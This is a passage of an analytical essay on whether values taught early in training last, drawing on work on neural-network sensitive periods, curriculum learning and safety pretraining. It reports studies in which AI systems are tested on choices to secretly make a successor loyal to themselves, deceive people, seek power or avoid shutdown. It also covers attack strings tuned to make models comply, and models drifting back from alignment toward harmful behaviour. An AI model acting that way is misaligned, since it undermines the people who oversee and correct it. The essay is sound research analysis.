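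These results favour an innate timetable in humans, because the models showed a sensitive period only when a loss of flexibility was built in. Constantinescu and colleagues still call this weak evidence. A penalty can produce a similar pattern without resembling anything in the brain, and other learners, including people, might still lose flexibility through experience alone. The researchers also raised the learning rate again when training on English began, as developers usually do when they retrain a model, and this may have given the models flexibility that adults lack.

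Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) repeated the test with speech in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* They trained models on recordings of parents talking to small children, 82 to 107 hours in each language, and tested whether the models could tell similar English sounds apart. Every model that learned Japanese or French first did worse than a model trained only on English. But models that spent longer on the first language before starting English generally did as well as those that started English sooner, or better.

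### How both results can be right

The experiments on pictures show that learning can produce a sensitive period in a network that does not age, though the experiments on language show that it does not always do so. Some sensitive periods therefore arise without a biological timetable, and some learners succeed without developing a sensitive period.

Part of the difference probably comes from the early experience itself. Blurred pictures leave out detail that the network has to use later. German is a complete language, and a model trained on it learns a good deal that also helps with English, such as how a sentence can refer back to something mentioned earlier. The models in the language experiments may also have been trained on enough text to overcome the effects of their early training, as the linear networks did when they were given more of the table.

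The training task seems to matter too. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022) trained a network to recognise actions from two frames of the same video. Early in training, they temporarily paired frames from different videos, so the network could not learn how to combine them. This lowered its final accuracy by up to 20%. The same disruption hardly affected a network of the same design that had first learned to fill in missing patches of the frames. RoBERTa learns by filling in missing words and GPT-2 by predicting the next one. Their training resembles filling in patches more than naming actions, which may be another reason they showed no sensitive period.

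Early experience may also leave traces that performance tests do not detect. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, looked for such traces in speech-to-text networks. They trained the networks on one language and then switched abruptly to another, to imitate the experience of children adopted by families abroad. These children usually forget their first language completely, yet as adults they may relearn its sounds unusually fast.

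A network trained on German and then on French soon lost its ability to recognize German speech. After 4,000 training steps in French, it predicted German text no better from a recording than from scrambled sound. Its French accuracy eventually reached 93.6%, against 93.7% for a network trained only on French. But its lowest layers, which process raw sound, still somewhat resembled those of a German-trained network. When it was retrained on German, it reached a set level of accuracy in 14% fewer steps than a network never trained on German. This advantage shrank most when the researchers replaced the lowest layers, and the higher layers kept practically no trace of German.

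Plantinga and colleagues kept the learning rate from falling, so a falling rate did not cause the lowest layers to resist change. They propose that these layers resist change because all the layers above depend on them, whereas little depends on the higher layers. This explanation fits the earlier experiments on pictures, in which blurring the pictures did lasting harm but giving them wrong names did not. It may also fit Koga and colleagues' result, since they tested the ninth layer of their model, well above the lowest.

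In most of the language pairs, the trace of early exposure was strongest after a moderate amount of training in the first language and then began to weaken. The researchers conclude that anyone who explains a sensitive period by biology should first show that it is stronger than learning alone would produce, though they do not rule out a role for biology.

### Networks that become worse at learning

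A network can also lose some of its ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This is broader than a sensitive period for a particular skill, but it could still give early lessons an advantage because later ones would have less effect.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge tested this in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026). They trained language models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then started again from the first language. After each round, they taught a copy of the model Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded it, so the original never saw any Vietnamese.

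At first, training on other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model began to learn it less well. The two smallest, with 5 and 12 million parameters, declined from the first round. One with 83 million declined only after the seventh, when it had trained on 280 billion tokens. The decline started later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. It also occurred when the mixture of languages stayed the same throughout, as it roughly does in ordinary pretraining. The largest model had 314 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the result does not show how soon a modern model would be affected.

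If large models decline in the same way, developers have a practical reason not to leave values until the end of training, but that would not mean that values learned early are safe. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared saved copies of a 1-billion-parameter model from different points in pretraining. The copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was initially better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but after both were trained to follow instructions, it was 2 to 3% worse on several tests. A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens.

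When Springer and colleagues added random noise to the parameters of smaller models, the same amount of noise did more damage to what a model had learned the longer it had trained. Premise 4 would lead us to expect the opposite. The tests measured general ability rather than values, but they don't support the idea that whatever a network learns first becomes steadily more secure.

### Immigrants and young voters

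Studies of people provide evidence more closely related to values. Cheung, Chudek and Heine (2011), in *Evidence for a Sensitive Period for Acculturation*, surveyed people who had moved from Hong Kong to Vancouver. Those who had spent more years in Canada identified more strongly with Canadian culture, but only if they had arrived young.

Political attitudes seem to settle a little later. Krosnick and Alwin (1989), in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, found that Americans' attitudes were most open to change in early adulthood and much more stable afterwards. Hatemi and colleagues, in the twin research described earlier, also found important changes in the teens and after people left home.

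Age could also matter because people live differently at different ages, even if there is no timetable and no flexibility has been used up. A boy who arrives in Vancouver at eight goes to a local school and plays hockey with Canadians. His grandfather, who arrives with him, may shop, worship and play cards in Cantonese for the next twenty years. After the same number of years in Canada, the boy has had far more contact with Canadian life and more reason to want to fit in. Political attitudes may become stable partly because people's circumstances do. By forty, many people have a long-standing job, spouse and circle of friends, and meet fewer people who might change their minds.

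A person can also identify with a culture without adopting its values. The boy may think of himself as Canadian and still share his grandfather's views on honesty, money and how to treat one's parents.

If these are sensitive periods at all, they come well after children form their first attachments in infancy. Early deprivation did have lasting effects on the Romanian adoptees in Britain, but mostly on things other than values. An immigrant of ten or a voter of eighteen already speaks a language fluently, knows a great deal about people and has many opinions, yet what they take on at that age can still last for decades. This is hard to reconcile with the proposal by Aydin and colleagues that developers should build values into a model from the first token. A supporter of the necessity view could reply that a secure infancy is what enables a teenager to form lasting commitments, but neither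 survey tested that.

### From perception to values

Results about seeing and hearing do not transfer easily to values, because they concern a learner's abilities rather than what it cares about. In the picture experiments, the change of names was probably the closest thing to a change of values. A network that first learned the wrong names later had to give the same pictures different names, much as a person might come to see the same lie as shameful rather than clever. The early training had no lasting effect. If values work the same way, developers could correct bad early values fairly easily, but later training could remove good ones just as easily.

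Values might still last if enough other learning came to depend on them. Plantinga and colleagues give this explanation for why the lowest layers resist change, and it is close to premise 2, that early values shape how a child organises later learning. A language model, however, can learn chemistry, law and several programming languages without relying on honesty, even if it is taught honesty first. Developers would have to train it so that other abilities depended on honesty, and Aydin and colleagues hope their single "I" would create that dependence.

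The network that forgot German also gives a reason to be careful about values that seem to be gone. Its French gave no sign that it would relearn German faster. Similarly, a model trained to stop flattering people might pass every test and still relearn the habit unusually quickly. Developers would find this out only by trying to retrain it. Such quick relearning would matter a good deal if models tend to slip back towards what they learned in pretraining.

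Developers may not need to teach a value early to make it last. Constantinescu and colleagues protected a language after their models had learned it, using a penalty they could have added at any point. Developers could try the same with honesty, even if they taught it last. But a penalty strong enough to keep the first language almost intact left the models barely able to learn another, and developers would face the same trade-off.

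## Whether learning must go from simple to complex

The order of a learner's lessons could matter as well as their timing. Premise 3 of the argument for the necessity view is that staging keeps each moral demand within a child's grasp. Most research on order concerns language, because grammatical mistakes are easy to count.

The psychologist Elissa Newport proposed around 1990 that children may learn language better than adults because they can take in less of it at once, an idea she called "less is more." A toddler who catches only three words of a long sentence has less to work out than an adult who hears all of it. If Newport is right, immaturity itself helps a child learn, and a learner without it could be worse off, contrary to the constraint view.

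### A network that had to start small

*Learning and development in neural networks* (Elman, 1993) is the best-known test of the idea that learning must go from simple to complex. Elman was puzzled that evolution had not shortened childhood, which leaves the young vulnerable and takes up so much of their parents' time. He suggested that a young child's limited memory might help the child learn.

He built a small network that read sentences one word at a time and predicted the next word. For memory, it received a copy of its previous internal state along with each new word. The sentences came from an artificial language of about two dozen words and ranged from "cats chase dogs" to "dogs see boys who cats who mary feeds chase". To predict well, the network had to learn which verbs take an object and match each verb to a singular or plural noun that might be several words back. Nothing in the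 input marked a word as a noun or a verb.

When Elman trained the network on the full language from the start, it failed even on its training sentences. It could match "boys" with "see" across a whole clause but wrongly produce "the girl chase" inside that clause. He got the same result with other starting conditions and network designs.

Elman then presented the sentences in stages. The network first went through 10,000 simple sentences five times. In the next four phases, it trained on new sets in which a quarter, half, three quarters and finally all of the sentences were complex. This time the network learned the language and could handle sentences it had never seen.

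Adults use relative clauses around children from the beginning, so children do not get such an orderly progression from simple to complex sentences. In a second version, Elman therefore used the full language throughout and gradually extended the network's memory. At first he wiped the memory after every third or fourth word. He lengthened this span over the next three phases and stopped wiping the memory in a fifth and final phase. The first phase took 12 passes through the sentences instead of five, but the final result was just as good.

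Elman proposed that a short memory acts as a filter. A network that can remember only three or four words can learn only from short sentences and fragments. From these it learns basic distinctions, such as singular and plural, which then limit the rules it can learn for longer sentences. A network that processes everything at once can find many rules that work some of the time, and it may settle on a bad one.

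He also described a case in which starting small does harm. A network has to answer "yes" only when exactly one of two switches is on. If its early training leaves out the example with both switches on, the network will typically learn to answer "yes" when any switch is on, because this rule fits every example it has seen. It then cannot correct the rule when the missing example is added.

Moral lessons could go wrong in the same way. In the easy cases that small children meet, such as giving a toy back, stopping hitting or saying sorry, the right thing to do is usually also what an adult tells them to do. A child who saw only such cases could learn either to do right or to obey. Staging would probably postpone the cases that distinguish the two, in which an adult tells the child to do something wrong. Most people learn the difference eventually, but developers who staged a model's moral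 training could not assume that the model would.

### Starting with the whole language

Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, tried to reproduce Elman's result with similar networks and found the opposite. They made the language slightly more like English by adding rules about meaning. For example, only people could walk something, and it had to be a dog. One of their six versions of the language had no such rules, which made it the closest to Elman's.

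They trained 240 networks, 20 on each of two schedules for each version. On one schedule, the networks made all 26 passes through a mixture in which 75% of the sentences were complex. On the other, they began with simple sentences, moved through mixtures that were 25% and then 50% complex, and spent only their last 11 passes on the 75% mixture.

Starting simple did not give better results on any version of the language, and it did clearly worse overall, especially on the version closest to Elman's. The networks that started with the full mixture learned the language well. Their average error fell from 2.6 before training to 0.024 on the version closest to Elman's and to 0.092 on the most English-like version.

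Rohde and Plaut explained that such networks learn simple patterns before complex ones, whatever order the sentences come in. A network that cannot yet distinguish nouns from verbs can learn little from a relative clause, so difficult sentences have little effect until it has learned the simpler patterns. Presenting simple sentences first would then be unnecessary and would delay useful examples.

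The two experiments also differed in their learning rates, measures of error and initial connection strengths. Rohde and Plaut's networks began with random connection strengths between −1 and 1, while Elman's began between −0.001 and 0.001. According to *On the effect of curriculum learning with developmental data for grammar acquisition* (2023), Rohde and Plaut later argued in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999) that earlier studies may have stopped training the networks on complex sentences too early.

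Stopping training early can also hide a benefit of staging. The same 2023 paper describes a 2009 experiment in which Bengio and colleagues first trained a language model only on passages made up of the 5,000 most common words, then expanded the vocabulary to 10,000 words, and so on. A model trained on random passages was ahead at first, but the staged model overtook it with enough training.

Elman suggested that early limits might be necessary for learning some complex subjects. This is no longer plausible for grammar in machines, because language models can take in far longer passages than his network could, and they learn excellent grammar from shuffled text. Newport could still be right about children, who learn from much less language and may learn differently from these networks.

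### A childhood's conversations in order

Researchers can also train a model on what adults say to children, in the order children hear it. In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on transcripts of about 11,000 English conversations with children, containing 29 million words, in three different orders. They did the same with a similar amount of conversation written by GPT-4, featuring children aged 2, 5, 10 and 15. The table shows how often the models preferred a grammatical sentence to a similar ungrammatical one.

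| Order of the conversations | Real conversations | Invented conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Youngest children first | 75.6% | 78.2% |
| Oldest children first | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| Shuffled | 76.9% | 79.5% |

Changing the order of a childhood made almost no difference. The gaps between orders are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, and the youngest-first order did not score highest in either column. A test of word meanings also showed almost no difference between orders.

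The order of remarks within a conversation mattered more. When Feng and colleagues shuffled the lines of each real conversation, the models did slightly worse on grammar and worse still on word meanings. Seeing "the red one" straight after "which cup do you want?" apparently helped them. Whether the child who answered was two or five made no difference.

However, the experiment had little chance of detecting a benefit from age order, because about 90% of the real speech was addressed to children aged two to five, and the test covers grammar that children mostly learn early. A curriculum that ran from speech to young children to debate among older teenagers might have a larger effect.

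Entrants to the BabyLM contest, which limits models to about as much language as a child encounters, have tested many other orderings. In the first contest, many used curriculum learning, which means presenting a model's training material in stages. Warstadt and colleagues reported that these attempts were largely unsuccessful, though a few brought modest improvements.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the attempts made since. Entrants have ranked texts by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and depth of grammatical nesting, but none of these has helped consistently. More recent entrants have used the model itself to determine the order, in one case ranking texts by how much they influence its predictions early in training. Such methods have substantially affected learning, although Bazin and colleagues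 caution that they may not resemble anything children do.

These results fit the original idea of scaffolding better than they fit a fixed curriculum. The tutor in the pyramid study adjusted to each child, whereas someone who sorts texts by sentence length sets the order before seeing how the learner responds. The comparison with scaffolding is limited, because the texts that influence a model most may not be ones that a person would call easy. But if staging works mainly by responding to the learner, developers may be able to automate it, which would support the substitute claim more than the strict claim.

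### Larger models

In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 language models that were small by present standards, mostly with 500 million parameters and some with 1 or 3 billion. They sorted web text by several measures of difficulty, including how varied its vocabulary was and how much it could be compressed. With the better combinations of difficulty measure and training schedule, models matched the accuracy of models trained on shuffled text in 18 to 45% fewer steps. Models trained in strict order from easy to hard had their clearest lead over roughly the first 4 billion of 10 billion tokens, and then the lead narrowed.

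Such a lead could come from the choice of text rather than its order. Halfway through training, a model given easy text first has been trained on only the easier half of the collection, which may be better written. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took all the text some of their models had been trained on up to the point where they performed best, shuffled it, and trained new models on it. The new models did better than those trained on the whole collection in shuffled order, so part of the gain came from the choice of text. But they did worse than the models trained on the same text in its original order, so the order helped too.

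The advantage could also survive later training. The researchers sorted only the first 10 billion tokens and followed them with 10 billion shuffled ones. The best model trained this way outperformed one trained entirely on shuffled text by 3.5%. They also report benefits in their larger models, and a gain of about 3.1% when they continued training to 100 billion tokens.

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, trained models for longer and found that the order of the training data had less effect on larger models. The models had between 14 and 410 million parameters, and all were trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Some were given the tokens in random order, and others were given them sorted by the age at which people usually learn the words, by how common the words are, or by how varied the verbs are.

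When models of up to 160 million parameters were trained on text in random order, their predictions improved at first but worsened late in training. Elgaar and Amiri connect this to the model's last layer, which has to turn a fairly small internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In a small model, this layer can reach its limit and deteriorate. Sorting the text reduced the problem, but a model trained on the most varied verbs first lost much of the benefit.

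At 410 million parameters, the difference between models trained on random text and on sorted text had almost disappeared. The researchers also trained models with 1 billion parameters on random text and on text sorted by verbs, and the differences were again smaller than in the small models. Sorting by verbs improved accuracy on one construction with question words by about 9 percentage points on average, but most of that gain came from the smallest models and there was none at 410 million parameters. Some orders also reduced accuracy on particular skills, and sorting by word frequency lowered it by about 14 points on phrases such as "at least" and "at most".

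The constraint view predicts that the benefit will shrink in this way. A small model struggles because its capacity is limited, and sorting its training text from simple to complex partly makes up for that. A model with capacity to spare has less to make up for, so it should gain less. If every learner needed this ordering, the largest models should have gained from it too.

Zhang and colleagues' results weaken this argument because they found gains in models with up to 3 billion parameters. The disagreement may come partly from how long each team trained its models. Zhang and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter model on 40 billion tokens in the main comparison, about 13 per parameter, while Elgaar and Amiri trained their 410-million-parameter model on over 700 per parameter. The larger models may therefore have stopped training while a good order still gave them a temporary advantage.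 However, that does not obviously explain the gain at 100 billion tokens, so the evidence favours the constraint view only slightly.

Neither study's definition of "easy" has much to do with childhood. The first texts in Elgaar and Amiri's orderings often contained computer code and specialised vocabulary, while the last ones included long lists of verbs. Sorting by difficulty also changed when each source appeared in training, so some of the effect may have come from training on programmers' forums before news, for example.

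### Whether hard lessons maintain easy ones

Order has had equally mixed effects when developers fine-tune a finished model, or train it further on a particular task. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, fine-tuned three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 mathematics problems. On a test of school word problems, a Llama model scored 62.5% after training on shuffled problems, 60.4% after starting with the problems that had the fewest reasoning steps, and 70.9% after starting with those that had the most. On a harder test, starting with the fewest steps gave the best score of the three. Each test had only 512 questions, so gaps of two or three points may be due to chance, but a gap of ten points probably is not.

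Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, offer an explanation for such inconsistent results. They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on three kinds of problem. Going from easy to hard worked best for Sudoku, with 20.5% correct against 16.4% for random order. Random order worked best for programming, with 60.7% against 58.0%. For a set of mathematics problems, the best schedule went from easy to hard but replaced half of the examples at each stage with random ones.

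The explanation depends on what practice at one level of difficulty does to performance at another. Each level has a gradient, which shows how the model's error at that level changes as its parameters change. If g<sub>i</sub> is the gradient for easy problems and g<sub>j</sub> the gradient for hard ones, a small training step on hard problems lowers the error on easy ones by roughly

η × (g<sub>i</sub> · g<sub>j</sub>),

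where η is the learning rate and the dot multiplies the two gradients together number by number and adds up the results. A step on the easy problems themselves would lower that error by η × (g<sub>i</sub> · g<sub>i</sub>). The ratio of the two is

R = (g<sub>i</sub> · g<sub>j</sub>) / (g<sub>i</sub> · g<sub>i</sub>).

R is 1 if practising hard problems improves the model's performance on easy ones as much as practising the easy ones would, 0 if it has no effect on that performance, and negative if it makes the model worse at them.

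In Sudoku, the hardest puzzles had a high R for all the easier ones, so the model could end its training on hard puzzles and stay good at the rest. In programming and mathematics, R was much lower, and the model needed to return to earlier material. Ding and Ye then built a schedule that measured R during training and returned to whichever levels were benefiting least. It did better than all three fixed schedules on every task.

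This matters for value stability, because staging would help an early value last only if later demands kept exercising it. A teenager deciding whether to break a confidence must think about why people keep them, which may strengthen her habit of doing so. A press officer who spends ten years writing statements that are misleading but not false may find it harder to be straightforward at home. Both started with the same simple lesson and moved on to harder cases. Developers could measure something like R for honesty and return to plain cases whenever training on difficult ones seemed to be weakening it, much as parents remind a twelve-year-old to say thank you.

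### Speed, skill and robustness

Staging can speed up learning, raise the learner's final level of skill, or make the skill more robust to changes in conditions. An improvement in one does not imply an improvement in the others. For example, two people may play a piano piece equally well at home, though one learned it in half the time and only the other can play it in front of an audience.

The main benefit Zhang and colleagues found was faster learning, which lowers computing costs. Speed has little to do with whether values last, since a model that learned honesty in half the time could lose it just as easily. Elman, Rohde and Plaut, and Feng and colleagues mainly measured skill. Their findings disagree, but on balance they suggest that machines can reach the same skill without a staged start.

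Two results come closest to showing robustness. In the work of Zhang and colleagues, the lead survived training on shuffled text, and in Elgaar and Amiri's work, sorting protected the small models. In both cases, however, the later training was more of the same kind and did not reward the model for giving up what it had learned. Jia and colleagues tested their models on mathematics problems from outside the training set, a mild change of conditions, and found that no single order was reliably best.

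Research on vision gives some support for an immature start. Feng and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Sheybani and colleagues, who trained networks on data from infants. The networks ended up performing better when the data followed the order of development than when that order was reversed. This is evidence that order can matter, but it does not by itself show that the natural order is better than a shuffled one.

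An immature start might also make vision more robust. Newborns see only blurred shapes. A learner that starts this way could come to rely on overall shape, which stays visible in fog or poor light when fine texture does not. But the blurred period would have to be short, because prolonged blur did lasting harm in the experiments by Achille and colleagues.

Robustness is the only one of these benefits that resembles value stability, and only partly. A network that recognises a dog in fog has kept an ability under difficult conditions, but stable values must also withstand reasons to abandon them. None of these studies measured a model's values, so they cannot show whether a model that learned honesty from easy cases first would be any harder to persuade to lie.

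## Early and late value training in language models

A few experiments have measured something closer to values by teaching language models good conduct at different points in training and then checking how they behave. These experiments bear most directly on the prediction by Aydin and colleagues that values will be harder to dislodge if a model learns them from the first token of training. On the constraint view, early training has no special advantage, and a good lesson should work whenever the model has enough data and ability to learn it.

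### A sheltered start

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained language models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, mathematics, code and machine-written text. They made their safety material from harmful web pages. Another language model rewrote many of these pages, keeping the facts but explaining why the behaviour in them was dangerous. They turned the most harmful pages into short conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request and says why. For some models, they also marked harmful passages as potentially unsafe by scattering a tag through them.

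Some models received this safety material from the first token. Others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining and received the safety material after that. The last group trained only on safe text and never received the safety material.

The researchers then generated text from the models in two ways. In ordinary sampling, a model picks each token at random from its ten most likely candidates. In a guided method called SafeBeam, the model extends ten continuations at once and repeatedly discards the half it rates most likely to lead to the unsafe tag. SafeBeam therefore depends on how well the model has learned to connect the tag with harmful text.

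Sam and colleagues counted how often each model complied with harmful requests straight after pretraining, after training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and after one further pass through a set of school mathematics problems. They included the mathematics because harmless training can weaken a model's refusals even when it has nothing to do with safety. They also attacked each model with strings of characters that a search program had tuned to make it comply. The table shows which starting points gave the safest models.

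| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| Tuned attacks | little difference | 20% or 60% |

An immediate start did not come first in every row, as it should have if the earliest values were always the most secure. The mathematics test is the closest to a test of stability, since it measures whether a lesson survives training on something else. Under ordinary sampling, a start at about 20% did best on that test, and the 60% start was no longer among the safest. Perhaps safety training can start too late, but it does not seem to need to start immediately.

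Including safety material from the start of training had one clear advantage besides the one seen with SafeBeam. Sam and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell safe text from harmful text using only the activity in a model's last layer. It did best on models that had received the safety material from the beginning, especially with the tags, so those models evidently represented the difference more clearly. This doesn't show that they valued safety, because deliberately producing harmful text also requires knowing the difference.

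Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language and the world before it can internalize safety lessons, and that a model taught too early may learn shallow rules of thumb. They compare this to how people usually learn to read and count before they learn about wars. They have not tested the explanation, but if it is right, it supports staging and counts against committing to values from the first token, both of which Aydin and colleagues recommend.

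The experiment also has a confound, because models that started earlier received more safety material. Depending on when they started, they received it over 600, 480 or 240 billion tokens of pretraining. Sam and colleagues answer that more material did not consistently make models safer, so the amount cannot be the whole explanation. This rules out that more is always better, but there could still be a best amount. To separate amount from timing, an experiment would have to give every model the same amount of safety material and vary only when it came.

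Once a model began receiving safety material, it continued to receive it until the end of pretraining. The necessity view is about what remains after a child's upbringing stops, so a closer test would give a model the material early and then withhold it. The models that started late had also been trained on text filtered for harmful content until then, so they do not show what happens when developers correct a model already trained on unfiltered internet text.

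### Documents about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues changed what their models read about AI instead of teaching them refusals. They tested their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 4,174 two-choice questions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it share the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values while appearing to obey. In others, the AI has a chance to deceive people, gain power or avoid being shut down.

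For each of the 2,671 questions drawn from sources such as articles and podcasts, other language models wrote thousands of documents about AI systems that faced a similar choice and behaved well. The documents included news reports, lectures and film summaries. Because training on these documents prepares the model for the questions they cover, the researchers had none written for the remaining 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks.

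Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the bad option 45% of the time on the first set of questions, while the model that had read the added documents, about 1% of its training text, chose it 9% of the time. On the textbook questions, the added documents lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. Tice and colleagues also trained a model on text from which they had removed most mentions of AI. It chose the bad option 31% of the time on the first set, so removing bad examples helped less than adding good ones.

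All the models then went through the same post-training on about two million example conversations, followed by 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. After this, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time and the model with the added documents did so 9% of the time. The difference remained after further training on about 730 million tokens of Python programming and multiple-choice questions.

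These results support Aydin and colleagues' view that what a model reads in pretraining affects its later conduct. They give less support to the rest of the proposal, because the documents had no single "I", no grandfather and no progression from easy cases to hard ones. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, which is closer to what Aydin and colleagues have in mind. One set of stories added a cheerful, loyal AI companion to classic novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*. The stories helped much less than the plain documents. Many of the words in stories describe scenery and other characters, and the plain documents were also much more similar to the test.

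The documents affected little besides the conduct they described. They hardly changed the models' scores on a standard personality questionnaire. Before post-training, they lowered some scores for manipulativeness and callousness, but post-training removed most of the differences between models on those traits.

### The last tenth of training

Tice and colleagues also varied when the documents appeared in training. One version of the model was trained on them only during midtraining, roughly the last tenth of training before post-training. Another was trained on them only in an extra one billion tokens after midtraining. They did the same with documents about AI systems behaving badly. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option on the first set of questions. The last column is for models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

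| Added documents | Before post-training | After, no such instruction | After, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Good AI, throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Good AI, midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Good AI, last 1% only | 1% | 15% | 9% |
| Bad AI, throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Bad AI, midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 42% |
| Bad AI, last 1% only | 74% | 46% | 43% |

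Tice and colleagues conclude that adding good examples late captures most of the benefit. Before post-training, adding them late worked better than adding them throughout, and the later the documents came, the better the model did. After post-training, the midtraining version kept about four fifths of the improvement that came from adding documents throughout when the model was instructed to behave well, but only about half without that instruction. The version with documents in the last 1% kept nearly all of it either way.

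A model can train on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text, including stories about murderous robots, and then change its answers a great deal after half a billion tokens of better examples. This is some evidence against the idea that good values have to come early. People sometimes reform in middle age too, but rarely after so small an addition to what they have already learned.

The same results also give some support to early lessons, because the models taught later gave better answers at first but worsened more during post-training. Post-training raised the rate of bad choices in all three models that had read about good AI, probably because its safety examples dealt with rude or dangerous requests and not with AI systems seeking power. Without the instruction, the rate rose by 4 percentage points in the model that had read the documents throughout, by 18 in the midtraining version and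 by 14 in the last version.

That result fits premise 4, the claim that early values are harder to remove. But the model trained on the documents throughout received about 5.5 billion tokens of them, eleven times as many as the other two, and was still being trained on them at the end. Its advantage could come from the early start or simply from the repetition. As in the experiment by Sam and colleagues, no model was trained on the documents only early on.

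### Bad examples that came early

After post-training, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI from the start chose the bad option less often than the ordinary model, at 21% against 34% with the instruction to behave well. The two models trained on such documents only near the end did worse than the ordinary model, at 42% and 43%. This was the strangest result, because if early influences last, the model trained on these documents from the start should have done worst.

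Tice and colleagues suggest that the early bad examples may have made the behaviour easier for post-training to target. They draw on a 2025 finding by Kenneth Li and colleagues that some toxic text in pretraining can make a model easier to correct. A model trained on a lot of text about deception may represent it clearly as one thing, which later training can then weaken, just as it is easier to tell a boy to stop gloating if he already knows what gloating is. Sam and colleagues' results before any post-training are consistent with this, since under ordinary sampling their least safe models were the ones trained only on safe text.

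Timing seems to explain only part of the result. Without the instruction, post-training lowered the ordinary model's rate by 10 percentage points. It lowered the rate by 24 points in the model that had read bad examples throughout, by 23 in the midtraining version and by 28 in the last version. So all three models that had read about bad AI became much easier to correct, whenever they had read about it. The models that read about it late ended up worse mainly because they started so much higher.

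It is less clear why recent bad examples raised the rate so much more than bad examples throughout pretraining did. The model trained on them throughout even improved early in midtraining, while its training data still included them, and Tice and colleagues cannot explain why. A full run costs about $35,000, so they trained only one model of each kind, and chance may have contributed.

Still, the pattern is roughly the reverse of the one in image networks, where early blur did the lasting harm. It also counts against a simple version of the necessity view, in which a model can't recover from a bad upbringing. In this experiment, a model trained on five billion tokens of bad role models turned out better than one with no special upbringing.

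### A pull towards pretraining

Pretraining might also dominate because there is so much of it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a model under further training tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining. They call this tendency elasticity and compare a model to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the pair, the stiff spring stretches a little and the weak one a lot. In their theory, the amount of data plays the part of stiffness:

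(size of the pretraining data) × (change in the fit to it) ≈ (size of the alignment data) × (change in the fit to it).

Here "alignment data" means the examples developers use in post-training to teach good conduct, and "fit" means how well the model predicts a set of data. Tice and colleagues used 550 billion tokens before post-training, nearly 140 times the about 4 billion they used in the main part of post-training. Taken literally, the formula implies that a little unrelated training would disturb what the model learned from those 4 billion tokens on the order of a hundred times as much as it would disturb what the model learned earlier.

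Ji and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they saved copies of a model at successive points in fine-tuning. They trained an earlier copy on answers from a later one, and the later copy on answers from the earlier one. Training the later copy on the earlier one's answers was easier in every comparison, but sometimes only slightly. On one set of questions about truthfulness, the error was 0.1719 in this direction and 0.1721 in the other. This direction may also have been easier only because the earlier copy's answers were easier to predict.

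The second test bears more directly on whether values last. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on up to 2,000 examples of unsafe ones. The models trained on the most safe answers started out safest, but they lost that safety fastest and ended up less safe than those trained on fewer. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues take as a sign that the models were close to their original behaviour. They found the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining.

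The theory from Ji and colleagues treats everything a model has learned from as a single dataset, regardless of order. Pretraining has more influence because it uses more text, and a value taught last would be just as secure if the same amount of text supported it. Aydin and colleagues could cite all this as evidence for putting values into pretraining, but it supports doing so only because pretraining is large, not because it comes early. If Ji and colleagues are right, developers need a great deal of good text and can use it at any stage of training.

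Later work suggests the theory is incomplete. Tice and colleagues found no return to the earlier behaviour when they trained their finished models on programming and multiple-choice questions. Half a billion tokens of good examples in the last 1% of training also had a large effect that survived eight times as much post-training, so the amount of data cannot be all that matters.

The content of the later training probably matters too. Ji and colleagues trained their models to do the opposite of the earlier lesson, while Tice and colleagues used unrelated material. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual examples and argues that some set off the return much more than others, especially those whose answers differ most from the aligned model's own. Similarly, an honest employee can study accountancy for years and stay just as honest,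 but a month of writing misleading brochures may change her.

### Bad advice that spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that models trained on a narrow kind of bad conduct then behaved badly in unrelated areas, an effect they called emergent misalignment. This is a severe test for early values, because later training that seems minor can do broad damage.

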